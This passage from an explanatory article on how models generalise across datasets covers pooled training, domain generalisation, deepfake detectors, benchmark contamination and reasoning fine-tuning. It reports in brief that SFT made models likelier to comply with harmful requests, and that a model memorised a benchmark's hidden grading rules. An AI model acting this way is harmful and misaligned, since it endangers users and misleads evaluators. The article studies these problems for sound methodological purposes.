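| TimeLMs | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 | 59.3 | 70.6 | 63.7 |
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 | 53.8 | 78.3 | 56.2 |
| BERT | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 | 50.7 | 60.9 | 50.7 |
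| SVM | 49.6 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 51.8 | 59.3 | 46.7 |

With training sets of equal size, the mix beats the best single dataset by 3 to 10 points for the four language models. But the pooled models trained on part of all twelve datasets, while the single-source models trained on only one, so the twelve-dataset averages don't measure cross-dataset performance for the pooled models.

One dataset, on prejudice against East Asians, also strongly affects the gain from mixing. Hateful tweets make up 97% of its test set, so labelling every tweet hateful scores 49. Language models trained on the small mixes score 49 to 54 on it, while the single-source models score 10 to 20. Without this dataset, the gain disappears for TimeLMs and RoBERTa, though BERTweet still gains 7.5 points.

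The new tweets are the only real test on unseen data, and on them the full pool scores 7 to 22 points below the small mix for all five models. Antypas and Camacho-Collados take this as a sign that balancing the classes matters. However, their test set is very small, with 20 hateful tweets and a single annotator. A model that finds five of the 20 and raises five false alarms scores 63.5, while one that finds ten and raises ten false alarms scores 71.7. Five more correct detections are enough to produce a gap like the one for TimeLMs. The agreement between the five models is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be, because all of them were tested on the same 20 hateful tweets.

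If the effect is real, the cut-off for labelling a tweet hateful may explain it better than the quality of the data. About 29% of the tweets in the full pool are hateful, compared with 50% in the small mix. By Bayes' rule, this difference multiplies a model's predicted odds of "hateful" by about 2.5, so the model trained on the small mix flags more tweets. Lowering the full-pool model's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.29 should have much the same effect without discarding any data. If the full-pool model then scored as well as the small-mix model, the class balance would be the cause.

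### Pooled training for reading comprehension

Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MULTIQA*, controlled for size in the same way but tested on datasets outside the pool. Their models read a text and copy out the words that answer a question, and the score is the share of answers that match exactly. They trained a version of BERT on 75,000 examples from one large dataset, or on 15,000 from each of five, and tested it on five smaller datasets:

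| Target | Average single source | Best single source | Mix of five | Mix, five times the data | Target baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQ | 28.6 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 36.1 | 30.8 |
| CWQ | 15.8 | 19.7 | 18.2 | 20.7 | 27.1 |
| ComQA | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.9 | 31.3 | 51.6 |
| WikiHop | 8.9 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 52.9 |
| DROP | 5.1 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 17.9 |

The mix beats the average single source on every target, but it beats the best single source only on ComQA. Its advantage is that it avoids having to identify the best source, which would take labelled target examples. Increasing the mix to 375,000 examples adds 0.4 to 2.7 points. CQ is the only target where pooled training exceeds the target baseline, and it has just 1,300 training questions.

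WikiHop is a case where adding more training data from other datasets stops helping. Its questions are pairs, such as an entity and a relation, rather than sentences, and none of the source datasets has questions in that form. When Talmor and Berant further trained a model from the source datasets on at most 15,000 WikiHop examples, its score rose from 12.6 to 50.5. Training on WikiHop alone gave 52.9, so the WikiHop examples seem to account for nearly all of the gain.

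On other targets, combining the two kinds of data helped. A model trained on up to 15,000 NewsQA examples scored 37.9, or 42.1 if it had trained on the mix first. Across the large datasets, models first trained on a related source needed 49% of the target examples to come within 5% of their full score, compared with 86% for models without that earlier training.

### Pooling datasets with conflicting labels

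A pool can give a model a new shortcut, as it did with the two hospitals' X-rays, and it can also contain contradictory labels. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, prove that a model that sees only the input can't reach the best possible error when the right answer depends on the dataset. Let R_pool be the lowest error possible from the input x alone, and R_info the lowest error possible when the model also receives information m about the dataset, such as a description of its annotators. Then

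E[γ · 1(f_pool ≠ f_info)] ≤ R_pool − R_info ≤ P(f_pool ≠ f_info),

where f_pool and f_info are the best classifiers of each kind, 1(·) is 1 when they disagree and 0 otherwise, and γ is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest labels given x and m. The benefit of knowing m is therefore largest when the two classifiers often disagree and the informed one is confident.

If two equally large datasets have the same inputs but conflicting labels on 15% of them, a model trained on both will have an average error of at least 7.5% if it isn't told which dataset each input comes from. A model that is told which dataset's rules apply can avoid this error. To use such a model on a new dataset, someone has to give it useful information about that dataset's labelling rules. The alternative is to relabel the datasets under one definition before pooling them.

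### Changing the data to remove a known bias

When researchers know how the datasets differ, they can often change the training examples directly. Torralba and Efros suggest flipping images from left to right, which would remove the link between mugs and right-facing handles, although it also reverses any writing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes such alterations as a way of removing features. Randomly changing colours, for instance, makes colour a less reliable clue, which helps if colour is a shortcut but hurts if the task depends on it.

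When a dataset's negative examples are too narrow in range, Torralba and Efros recommend adding negatives from other datasets. Another option is to run existing models on a large unlabelled collection, remove the real positives from their detections by hand, and use the remaining false alarms as negatives. The new dataset will be unusually hard for the kinds of model that helped to build it, which makes later comparisons with those models unfair.

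### Penalising dataset-specific features

Researchers who don't know what differs have tried to make the model find out. Domain generalisation is the task of training on several datasets so that a model works on an unseen one. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the pool, an approach known as empirical risk minimisation. Many domain generalisation methods add a penalty:

average loss over the source datasets + β × penalty.

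The model turns an input into features and then classifies them. In domain-adversarial training, a second classifier predicts from the features which dataset the input came from, and the model's penalty grows with that classifier's accuracy. CORAL penalises differences between datasets in the means and covariances of their features. Invariant risk minimisation trains the model to produce features for which the same linear classifier is best on every training dataset.

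Matching feature distributions across datasets can remove useful information. If half the examples in dataset A are positive but only 5% of those in dataset B are, a model whose features have identical distributions in both would flag the same share of each as positive. One variant avoids this by matching the features separately within each label.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight such methods with ordinary training on seven image collections. They used the same network, the same image alterations and the same number of tuning trials for each, and trained 45,900 networks in all. They also compared three ways of choosing the settings. The results are in percent accuracy on the part left out of training:

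| Data for choosing settings | Ordinary training, all collections | Best other method, all collections | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | Invariant risk minimisation, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source examples | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each source left out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Target examples | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on four of the collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute its strong performance to a larger network, stronger image alterations and careful tuning, so some earlier gains may have come from comparing new methods with weak baselines. Domain-adversarial training did slightly better than ordinary training on VLCS, which combines four separately built datasets (78.7% against 77.4%).

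In Colored MNIST, the link between colour and digit changes from one part of the dataset to another. Invariant risk minimisation should remove this kind of shortcut, and it has a wide advantage when researchers choose its settings using target labels. Without those labels the advantage vanishes, because researchers can't tell from the source data which settings will work.

This conclusion mostly holds in more recent results. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teterwak and colleagues in which ordinary training, with further tuning, outperformed all the recent methods on the same collections. Zhu and colleagues suggest this happens because a single classifier can be correct on every dataset in the usual image benchmarks, so a model loses little by ignoring which dataset an example came from.

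Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison for models that combine inputs such as video and sound, tuning everything on source data. For three separately built datasets of people expressing opinions, ordinary training averaged 65.6% accuracy on the unseen dataset. The best of eight specialised methods averaged 66.6%, and four of the eight did worse than ordinary training. Models trained on the target dataset reached 75.2%.

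The gains were larger when the conditions changed within a single dataset. The best method beat ordinary training by 8.3 points at diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, and by about 5 points at recognising actions in an unfamiliar kitchen. Dong and colleagues call the improvements marginal overall, which understates these results. But it is hard to choose a method in advance. MBCD, the best method for recognising kitchen actions from video and sound, came last on motor faults, behind ordinary training.

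### Pretrained encoders and deepfake detection

Since then, much of the work has started with an encoder such as CLIP, which has already learned general features from a huge collection of images, and adapted it to the task. For example, *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) changes only selected parameters to preserve those features.

Deepfake detection is a good test of this approach, because new ways of faking faces keep appearing while researchers still train on the same dataset, FaceForensics++. Its training set has 720 real videos and 2,880 fakes made by four methods. *Revisiting Cross-Reconstruction for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Yang, Zhao and Wang, 2026) lists detectors trained on it and tested on the same five other datasets. The average AUC was 0.755 for a 2019 detector and 0.763 for one from 2023. It rose to 0.826 in 2024,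 0.896 in 2025 and 0.906 for the paper's own detector.

The last two detectors both use CLIP. When Yang and colleagues removed the two extra training objectives from their detector, it still averaged 0.877. The encoder and the way they attached it therefore account for more of the improvement since 2024 than those objectives. The detector is still weak on some new kinds of fake. Its single-frame AUC is 0.749 on images from DiT, which generates whole faces instead of altering existing ones.

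Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, tested their detector, GenD, on 14 other datasets. They built it on three different encoders and measured what each addition contributed. The scores are AUC on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Encoder | FaceForensics++, final version | Other datasets, frozen encoder | Other datasets, lightly tuned | Other datasets, final version |
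|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.0 | 76.0 | 90.3 | 91.2 |
| Perception Encoder | 98.9 | 70.7 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| DINOv3 | 98.8 | 74.9 | 91.3 | 91.6 |

The final source drop is about 7 points. Pretrained features alone don't achieve this, since a linear classifier on the frozen encoder scores only 71 to 76. Nearly all the improvement comes from tuning the encoder's normalisation layers, which contain about 0.03% of its parameters. When every parameter was tuned, the model quickly overfitted and transferred poorly. The averages include scores that vary widely between datasets, and the three versions score only 78 to 79 on DeepSpeak v2, from 2025.

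The choice of training videos also affected transfer. Yermakov and colleagues drew 20 training sets in which every fake had its original among the real videos, and 20 of the same size in which none did. Models trained on the paired sets scored higher on other datasets and overfitted more slowly. A fake and its original share a background, so the model can't use the background to tell them apart and has to rely on traces of the manipulation.

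Pretrained encoders also transfer well in medical imaging. In *Medical Image Segmentation*, Kutlusan and Li (2026) found this for models that outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions. They adapted 2.7% of the parameters of a small encoder, DINOv2, and compared it with two networks trained from scratch. On breast scans from the source dataset, the adapted model's overlap with the doctors' outlines was 0.80, against 0.82 for both networks. On scans from two other institutions, it scored 0.71 and 0.70, while the better network scored 0.65 and 0.63.

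The adapted model performed best on all eight outside test sets, and Kutlusan and Li chose its settings without using any of them. All 60 images in one of these test sets also appear in another, so there are only seven independent results. An in-dataset comparison alone would have favoured the networks trained from scratch on the breast scans.

### When target datasets become tuning sets

Deepfake researchers may be tuning their detectors to the target datasets, because many papers use the same few targets. Yang and colleagues compared versions of their detector on the same five datasets they used for their main result. Picking the best of many versions inflates its score. If 20 equally good versions each have a random error of 0.5 points, the best score will be about 0.9 points too high on average.

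That is enough to explain their lead of 0.5 points over the next detector, but not the rise of 15 points since 2019. Small leads are also doubtful because the measured score of a single detector can vary between studies. On the dataset Celeb-DF-v2, Yermakov and colleagues measured an AUC of 95.7 for the detector Forensics Adapter, while Yang and colleagues measured 92.9.

Yermakov and colleagues used target data more directly. Their models scored almost perfectly on held-out FaceForensics++ videos, which made those videos useless for choosing settings. They therefore built a validation set from the training or validation parts of four other collections, all of which also appear among the 14 test datasets. They kept the test videos themselves out of it. Averaging their published scores separately for these four datasets and the other ten gives:

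| Detector | Four datasets with validation data | Other ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Forensics Adapter | 80.2 | 91.7 |
| Effort | 79.4 | 92.2 |
| GenD with CLIP | 86.3 | 93.1 |
| GenD with Perception Encoder | 87.4 | 93.0 |
| GenD with DINOv3 | 85.7 | 94.0 |

GenD leads the better of its two rivals by 5.5 to 7.2 points on the four datasets, but by only 0.8 to 1.8 on the other ten. Tuning on similar videos may have produced much of the larger lead. The four datasets are also harder, so a better detector has more room to improve on its rivals' scores. But there was also room to improve on DFDC and KoDF, two of the other ten, where the rivals scored 85 to 88, and only one version of GenD beat them on either.

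In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, models trained the ordinary way scored 1.9 points higher on average when their settings were chosen with target examples, and 5.5 points higher on a collection of wildlife photos. Part of such a gain is real for that target, but it may not carry over to another.

Some target datasets therefore serve as tuning sets. Researchers can address this by reserving certain datasets for development, leaving them out of the headline average, and testing the finished model once on a dataset that nobody used to design it. Testing an older detector on that same dataset would show whether the newer model's lead holds up.

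### Matching the remedy to the cause

A higher score on the target doesn't prove that a remedy worked for the intended reason, so each one needs its own check:

| Cause of the drop | Remedy | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Varied sources, a lightly tuned pretrained encoder, or some target examples | The score rises on untouched test data, mainly for examples unlike the original source |
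| A shortcut | Paired or balanced examples, or alterations that remove the feature | Editing the feature changes fewer predictions, and accuracy rises where it points to the wrong label |
| Too narrow a set of negatives | Negatives from other datasets, including ones that resemble positives | False alarms fall on new kinds of negative while recall holds steady |
| Different label definitions | Relabelling, or telling the model which rules apply | The score rises on examples where the two definitions disagree |
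| Different label proportions | A new cut-off | F1 improves while AUC stays the same |
| Too few training examples | More data from the source or a close relative | The learning curve is still rising at the largest size |
| A harder target | A better model or more informative inputs | The target baseline rises too |

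## Applying the test to general-purpose language models

So far, every row of the matrix has had a known source dataset. A general-purpose language model instead learns from much of the public web, and its developers rarely publish a full list of its training data. Nobody can hold out part of an unknown source, so there is no source baseline. The target dataset may also not be new to the model, because the training data could include its questions or thousands of others in the same format.

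The cross-dataset test still works if researchers can find something else to compare with. When they fine-tune a model on one dataset, they can compare it with the untuned version. For a general model, they can write a new version of a known benchmark, with different questions of the same kind, and compare scores on the two. A small detector trained on a language model's internal states has a known source dataset, so researchers can use an ordinary train/test matrix.

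### Tuning on mathematics and testing on other tasks

There are two main ways to fine-tune a model on maths problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, and training makes those with a correct final answer more likely.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used both methods on the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, with the same maths questions. The SFT solutions came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They tested the tuned models on twelve benchmarks, eight of them outside maths. These are some of the results, in percent:

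| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of four | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting made-up answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

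The RL model improved on every measure, while the SFT model got worse at coding, medical questions, following instructions and spotting made-up answers. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in more than 20 published models. They concluded that RL-tuned models generalise well and that SFT-tuned models often lose general abilities.

Some of these changes look too large to be changes in ability. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model could get about half right by guessing. A score of 2.3% suggests that the scoring program failed to parse most of the answers. The planning score rose by more than 50 points under both methods, although neither trained the model on planning. On the other three reasoning tests outside maths, the SFT model gained only 0.9 points on average, compared with 9.5 for the RL model.

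Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in maths. This index has the same weakness as percent drop. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, improved only from 27.7 to 32.3 in maths. Dividing by this small gain gave it an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, compared with 79.6 for the RL model, even though the RL model scored higher on three of the four tasks.

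They also suggest that SFT does more damage because it changes the model's internal features more, but their measurements fit this poorly. On the four non-reasoning tests, the SFT model in the table had an average shift of 38.2 and an average score of 21.1, while the RL model had an average shift of 36.9 and an average score of 53.2. The second SFT model shifted much more, by 113.7, but scored higher than the first, at 29.0.

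### How the amount and source of training data affect transfer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the SFT experiment with the same base model and about 20,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they also found large gains in maths and weak transfer. With more passes, scores on many other tasks fell at first, then recovered and passed the base model's. The three tuned models below all had 640 training steps:

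| Training data | Maths (AIME24) | Science (GPQA) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| 20,000 solutions, one pass | 48.0 | 46.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 solutions, eight passes | 61.7 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 solutions, eight passes | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |

The models in the second and third rows processed the same number of examples, so repetition helped more than variety here. Testing only the one-pass model would have shown a gain of 2.7 points in science instead of 19.2.

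The quality of the solutions mattered too. Training on NuminaMath, a set of lower-quality maths solutions, cut the coding score from 37.5 to 20.4. Training on long solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised the science score to 53.0, so more than knowledge of maths carried over. Weaker base models gained little or got worse. SFT on long solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

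Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that comparisons of RL and SFT often give RL more data. In their setup, RL produced eight solutions per question, while SFT normally used one. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve other tasks, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per question scored lower than RL. It nearly caught up when trained on as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, and matched RL when trained on about 98,000 incorrect solutions as well.

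SFT on a mixture of solutions, 90% from the RL-tuned model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, did better than RL. Most of these solutions came from a model already trained with RL, so the result doesn't show that SFT could replace RL. Hou and colleagues also picked the best of three mixtures using the same tests, which favours SFT slightly.

Unreadable answers may have affected these results too. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, about what guessing would give. The RL model scored 45.7%, and the model trained only on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. MMLU-Pro accounts for 3 of the 10 points that RL added to the average.

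RL doesn't always transfer either. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), RL on maths improved performance on new maths problems but barely helped with coding or science, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles. Knowing whether a model was trained with SFT or RL is therefore not enough to predict transfer. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists four conditions that help SFT generalise: long worked solutions, sufficient training, good data and a strong base model.

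To test a newly tuned model, run it and its base model on the same benchmarks, with the same prompts and the same limit on answer length. *TMS* (2026), a paper about a fine-tuning method, tunes a model on one task at a time and measures transfer as

transfer = (1/|T|) Σ [S_b(tuned) − S_b(base)],

where T is the set of tasks not used for tuning and S_b is the score on task b. A single test can dominate this average, so each task's change should appear separately. Researchers should also count unreadable and cut-off answers, and test versions saved at several stages of training. A second copy of the base model, tuned on the target's training examples, provides the target baseline.

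A lower score after tuning doesn't always mean lost ability. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small models that had seen a maths benchmark's test questions during training. Further supervised fine-tuning on the benchmark's training questions could lower their test scores by overwriting the memorised answers. Testing the models on new questions would help distinguish this from a real loss of ability.

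### Fresh twins of known benchmarks

GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, came out in 2021, and by 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether models had memorised it. They commissioned GSM1k, a comparable set of 1,205 new problems, inspired by an earlier project that rebuilt the ImageNet test set. People wrote the problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K's.

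Two tests with human participants measured how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a timed test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes.

Accuracy on GSM1k was up to 8 points lower than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every model size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models whose accuracy dropped could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

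The timed test was too small to rule out that GSM1k is harder than GSM8K. If the two averages are independent, their difference has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 problems, nearly a fifth of the total. The other models' scores are better evidence, because several Claude models scored higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which would be surprising if GSM1k were much harder. Comparing many models partly makes up for the missing target baseline.

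Memorisation seems to explain some of the drop. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to lose more on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.6. But *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked benchmarks, points out that such a drop could also come from imperfect matching or from overfitting to GSM8K's style. It suggests training a classifier to tell the two sets apart using simple surface features, much like the test used on conversation datasets. If the classifier does no better than chance, the matching probably worked.

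A newer twin, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on DeepSWE to 62.5% on MaxxBench, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, and these results can't rule that out because both models scored lower. A model that did equally well on both versions would be useful evidence against that explanation.

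### Finding memorised questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes a direct search for memorised questions. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. If a model went on to write out another test question in full with its reference answer, and neither was in the prompt, that question counted as leaked. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 80.1% of the GSM8K test questions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base for 0.8%. ERNIE also reproduced a typing error from a coding benchmark.

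The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. The lower score underestimates ERNIE's ability, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On the 19.9% of questions that ERNIE didn't recite, its accuracy works out at 17.2/19.9, or about 86%, compared with 92% on the ones it did. But a model can remember a question without reciting it, so the 86% may be inflated too. A new set of questions written to match GSM8K would give a better estimate.

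Models can also memorise a benchmark's hidden grading rules. One task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list the task's instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro included four vocal ranges that appear only in the hidden tests. This example alone is weak evidence, since music textbooks give standard vocal ranges. However, the model listed apparent hidden rules for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. In an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, the model kept following a hidden rule even after they edited the task to contradict it.

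### Practice with the format

A fresh twin of a benchmark has the same format, so it can't show whether a model has practised that format. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a benchmark's task during training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the training data. They don't consider this cheating, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

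They compared 56 base models, divided into those trained before and after November 2023, by fitting

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C the computation used in training, c the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, and r the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage for the same computation. It was 7.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to 0.5 points on both.

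Another experiment helps separate the effect of format from that of memorised questions. In the standard versions of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the model doesn't see a list of options, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage over older ones on these versions. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options as MMLU does, newer models had an advantage of roughly the same size as on MMLU. Since the questions were the same both times, practice with multiple choice explains the advantage much better than memorisation does.

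The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model can learn maths as well as the format from 600,000 maths examples. The equal scores after tuning show that this training can close the gap, but not that the newer models did better only because they were more familiar with the test.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that the choice of training data also matters. When they tuned one model on 1,000 examples, its accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the source of the examples. Their alternative applies reinforcement learning first to one labelled example, then to the benchmark's own questions without the answers. The model answers each question several times, and training rewards the most common answer.

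In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After Wang and Heckel trained all the models further with reinforcement learning (RL), the gap almost disappeared, although a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept a lead. They suggest that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But RL might also have taught the base model some of the skills that the others had gained from fine-tuning. The models did about equally well on questions left out of the RL training, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out new skills.

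Each explanation predicts different results:

| Experiment | If the model memorised questions | If it practised the format |
|---|---|---|
| New questions in the old format | The score falls | The score holds |
| Old questions in a new format | Much of the advantage may remain | The advantage shrinks |
| Equal task training for all models | A lead can remain on the old questions | The lead shrinks or disappears |

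This gives a procedure for testing a general model:

1. Write new questions using the original benchmark's instructions, and keep them private.
2. Check that people solve both sets equally often and that neither they nor a classifier can easily tell them apart.
3. Test many models on both sets, and compare each model's drop with those of models that had similar scores on the original.
4. If only some models drop, check whether they can recite the original questions.
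5. Put both sets into a second format and test all the models again.

### Hallucination detectors on new benchmarks

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. Some detectors look for them using the numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes text. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) had the language model Llama 3.1 8B judge whether answers to questions were factually correct, and trained small networks on its internal layers to recognise when its judgement was wrong.

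The answers came from three benchmarks. HaluEval has 10,000 questions with false answers written by language models, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions. ReFact has 1,001 questions with longer answers, in which someone has altered a few details. The F1 scores for one of the two main designs were:

| Source ↓ / Target → | ReFact | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFact | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
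| HaluEval | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

Each score is an average of ten runs, except in the ReFact row, where it comes from a single run. The other nine ReFact runs had an F1 of zero on validation data, so Preiß left them out. Across all the runs he kept, F1 averaged 0.72 on the source benchmark and 0.44 on the others. HaluEval's in-dataset score may be slightly too high, because he used its test set to choose among 130 designs.

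Part of the drop in F1 may come from differences in how often the language model is wrong. But Preiß also calculated how reversing every verdict the detector flagged would change the language model's accuracy. Accuracy falls if fewer than half of the flagged verdicts are wrong, because the reversals then introduce more errors than they correct. It rose by about 20 points for the detector trained and tested on HaluEval and by 13 points for the one trained and tested on TruthfulQA, but it always fell when a detector was tested on a benchmark other than the one it was trained on.

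It also fell by 3 points when the ReFact detector was used on ReFact itself. The detector's precision there must be below 0.5, so its F1 of 0.65 implies a recall above 0.9. It caught nearly all the wrong verdicts but also flagged at least as many right ones. Flagging nearly everything can produce a respectable F1, which may also be why the detector has the best cross-dataset scores on HaluEval and TruthfulQA, so the matrix is poor evidence that ReFact is the best source.

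The new designs scored higher than four simpler ones on the benchmarks they were trained on, but almost the same on other benchmarks. The simpler designs averaged 0.64 on their source benchmarks and 0.43 on the others. Training one design on two benchmarks in turn raised its average on benchmarks other than the last from 0.43 to 0.47, but these included the first benchmark it had trained on, so not all of them were new to it.

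The drop could come from unfamiliar kinds of answer or from shortcuts. In one HaluEval example, the true answer is just the name of a magazine, while the false one is a full sentence. If this pattern is common, answer length would help a detector on HaluEval but not necessarily on other datasets. Testing a detector given only the answer's length and the language model's verdict would show how much length helps.

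A test of this kind of detector should use the same language model and prompt throughout and fill a matrix with results from several benchmarks. The results should include AUC as well as F1, and the language model's error rate on each benchmark.

### Why benchmark scores still correlate

These drops may seem hard to reconcile with the fact that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

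score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on b rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula had an average R² of 0.81, though it was fitted to those same scores. The capability numbers also predicted a separate measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, with an R² of 0.85. For someone choosing between general models, a score on one benchmark is therefore useful evidence about the others.

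However, the correlation between models' scores on two benchmarks is a poor measure of how far scores drop. If every model scores 20 points lower on benchmark B than on benchmark A, the correlation is still perfect. One unusual model also has little effect on the correlation. Suppose 100 models average 55 points on A with a standard deviation of 20, and each model's score on B is its score on A plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation is 0.97. Now add a model tuned on A that scores 80 on A and 45 on B. Its score on B is 35 points lower than the pattern predicts, but the correlation only falls to 0.96.

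Model size may cause much of the correlation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the main factor behind the scores seemed to be a proxy for size. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, but fine-tuning changes a model's skills without making it larger. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, SFT raised the average maths score by 22 points and lowered the average on non-reasoning tests by 25. A correlation among models of many sizes gives no reason to expect a gain in maths to come with a loss on other tests.

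Ho and colleagues found exceptions among general models too. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. To check a tuned model in the same way, an evaluator can fit the formula to general models, estimate the tuned model's capability from benchmarks unrelated to its tuning data, and compare its predicted and actual scores on the benchmark it was tuned for. Repeating these steps with the base model shows whether the difference was there before tuning.

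## Deciding what a benchmark score supports

A researcher whose classifier scores 83% on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, might use that score to support any of four claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The classifier will be right about 83% of the time on more photos of the same kind | Enough test photos that played no part in training or tuning |
| It will do about as well on photos from elsewhere | Scores on datasets from elsewhere, including the place where someone will use it |
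| It is better than a rival | Both classifiers' scores under the same protocol, with a lead larger than the noise |
| It can recognise objects | Good scores on several datasets that measure this ability, and tests for shortcuts |

A large drop in score on another dataset contradicts the second claim. The first claim can still be true, and so can the third if the rival model's score drops just as far. Whether the drop counts against the fourth claim depends on what the other dataset measures.

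### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

It is hard to say what counts as "the same kind" in the first claim. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to rebuild ImageNet's test set as closely as they could. They followed ImageNet's documented search process to collect new Flickr photos uploaded around the same time as the originals. Paid workers then looked at grids of 48 photos and picked out the ones that showed a given object, as workers had done for the original test set.

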